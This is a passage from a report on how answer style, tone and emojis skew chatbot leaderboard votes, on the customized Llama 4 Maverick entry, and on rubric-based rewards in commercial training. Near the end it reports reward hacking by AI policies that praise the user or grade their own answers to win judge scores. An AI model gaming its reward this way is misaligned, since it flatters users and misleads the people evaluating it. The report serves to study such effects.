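| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

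Before the adjustment, five models tied for sixth place in the ranking across all prompts, so a modest change in score could move a model past many others. The leader kept its place after the adjustment, so style can't be the whole reason it led.

LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. Working through a problem step by step makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right, and style control would then discount a real gain in accuracy. The matched edits by Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that this happens. People mostly rejected padding in those comparisons, yet longer answers have an advantage in Arena votes, so some of that advantage probably comes from what the extra words contained, although the two groups of voters also differed.

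The effect of style also depends on the task. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena left its ranking of search-equipped models without style control in August 2025 because style affected votes differently in that ranking. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and how long answers take to load.

### Tone and emojis

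Arena's *Sentiment Control* extends the method to emojis and tone, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five categories from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of the time against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking after the adjustment, while Claude 3.7 rose.

Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and Arena suggests that many of them responded to users who had asked the chatbot to insult them. A refusal would probably count as neutral or mildly negative and lose because it didn't do what the user asked. The tone categories therefore partly measure whether an answer followed the request, which is one reason not to read the coefficients as the effect of friendliness alone.

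Despite these effects, Arena votes seem to reflect intelligence more than style. In a draft paper analyzing the votes, Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, attributes 61% of the average user's gain from newer models to greater intelligence, and 71% for coding.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick and cited an LMArena score of 1417, which put the model in second place. The score was for an "experimental chat version" that differed from the version developers could download.

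After questions about the experimental model, LMArena released more than 2,000 of its comparisons for public review. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers in them were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said it was changing its policies and that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

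*Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* (heise online) points out that the model's name on the site included the word "Experimental" and that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. But nothing on the leaderboard indicated that the result came from a model readers couldn't get.

With style control on, the experimental version dropped from second place to fifth. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. So length and formatting, as style control measures them, explain only a small part of the difference between the versions. The rest could come from tone and emojis, which the method didn't yet cover, or from differences in answer quality. The Decoder cautions that score differences between models were often small, which makes a fall of 30 places look larger than it is.

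Meta did not publish how it customized the model. It may have trained it against a reward model fitted to human votes, written example answers in a style that voters like, or chosen the most popular of several versions. By April 2025, LMArena (2025) had run more than 300 pre-release evaluations of models, and any developer who tries several versions and keeps the winner is doing best-of-n sampling with voters' preferences as the proxy. The episode is good evidence that developers optimize for a preference score once it has commercial value.

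Arena has since changed its methods several times. From September 2025, it marked the scores of models tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough new votes came in. In May 2026, it began correcting one type of vote for a bias toward the answer on the left. In June, it added a ranking of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) based partly on user actions, such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt.

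Measures of behavior also have flaws. One of Arena's agent scores originally gave models credit for fixing a mistake after the user corrected them, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. In September 2026, Arena replaced that rule with one that also gives credit for getting things right the first time.

### Rubrics in commercial training

Developers trained commercial models with written criteria before "rubric" became the common term. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's method for teaching models when and how to refuse. The criteria are short true-or-false statements about an answer, for example that it contains an apology or that it judges the user. Which statements should be true depends on the request. The model should refuse to help with a crime, briefly and without lecturing, but should answer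 a harmless question.

In OpenAI's method, a language model estimates how likely each statement about an answer is to be true, and a weighted sum of these estimates becomes a reward. OpenAI fitted the weights to artificial answers ranked by the rules, instead of setting them by hand. It added this reward to the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. On a measure that combines safe behavior with avoiding needless refusals, the method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback about safety. OpenAI said it had used such rewards since the launch of GPT-4.

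These rules had a narrower purpose than most rubrics. They covered refusals, where OpenAI already knew what it wanted, and checking whether an answer apologizes is much easier than checking whether medical advice is complete. The design also shows that a developer can combine a preference score with written criteria, although a policy trained on the sum can exploit errors in either.

Later models use rubrics for general conversation. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2 (2025), a judge model scores general tasks using a separate rubric for each prompt, as in most of the training experiments above. Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how the model of that name judges its own answers by comparing them in pairs under several sets of rubrics. Moonshot also trains the judge on tasks with checkable answers, to keep its judgments on open-ended tasks tied to objective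 results.

One set of Moonshot's rubrics covers general aims such as clarity and staying grounded. Another is specifically for preventing reward hacking. It forbids answers that open by complimenting the user or the question, and answers that explain why they are good. The second rule targets much the same trick that appeared in the AdvancedIF experiments, where policies wrote evaluations of their own answers. Moonshot had evidently seen or expected these habits, but its report does not measure how common they were or how much the rules reduced them.

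The Kimi K2 report acknowledges a likely side effect. The system may prefer responses that sound confident even when a question is ambiguous, because the rules discourage disclaimers and self-qualification and the other rubrics favor clear, decisive answers. Lamparth and colleagues suspected that their length penalty had a similar effect. Anyone can find the cause by reading Kimi K2's criteria, and a developer could add one that gives credit for stating real uncertainty.
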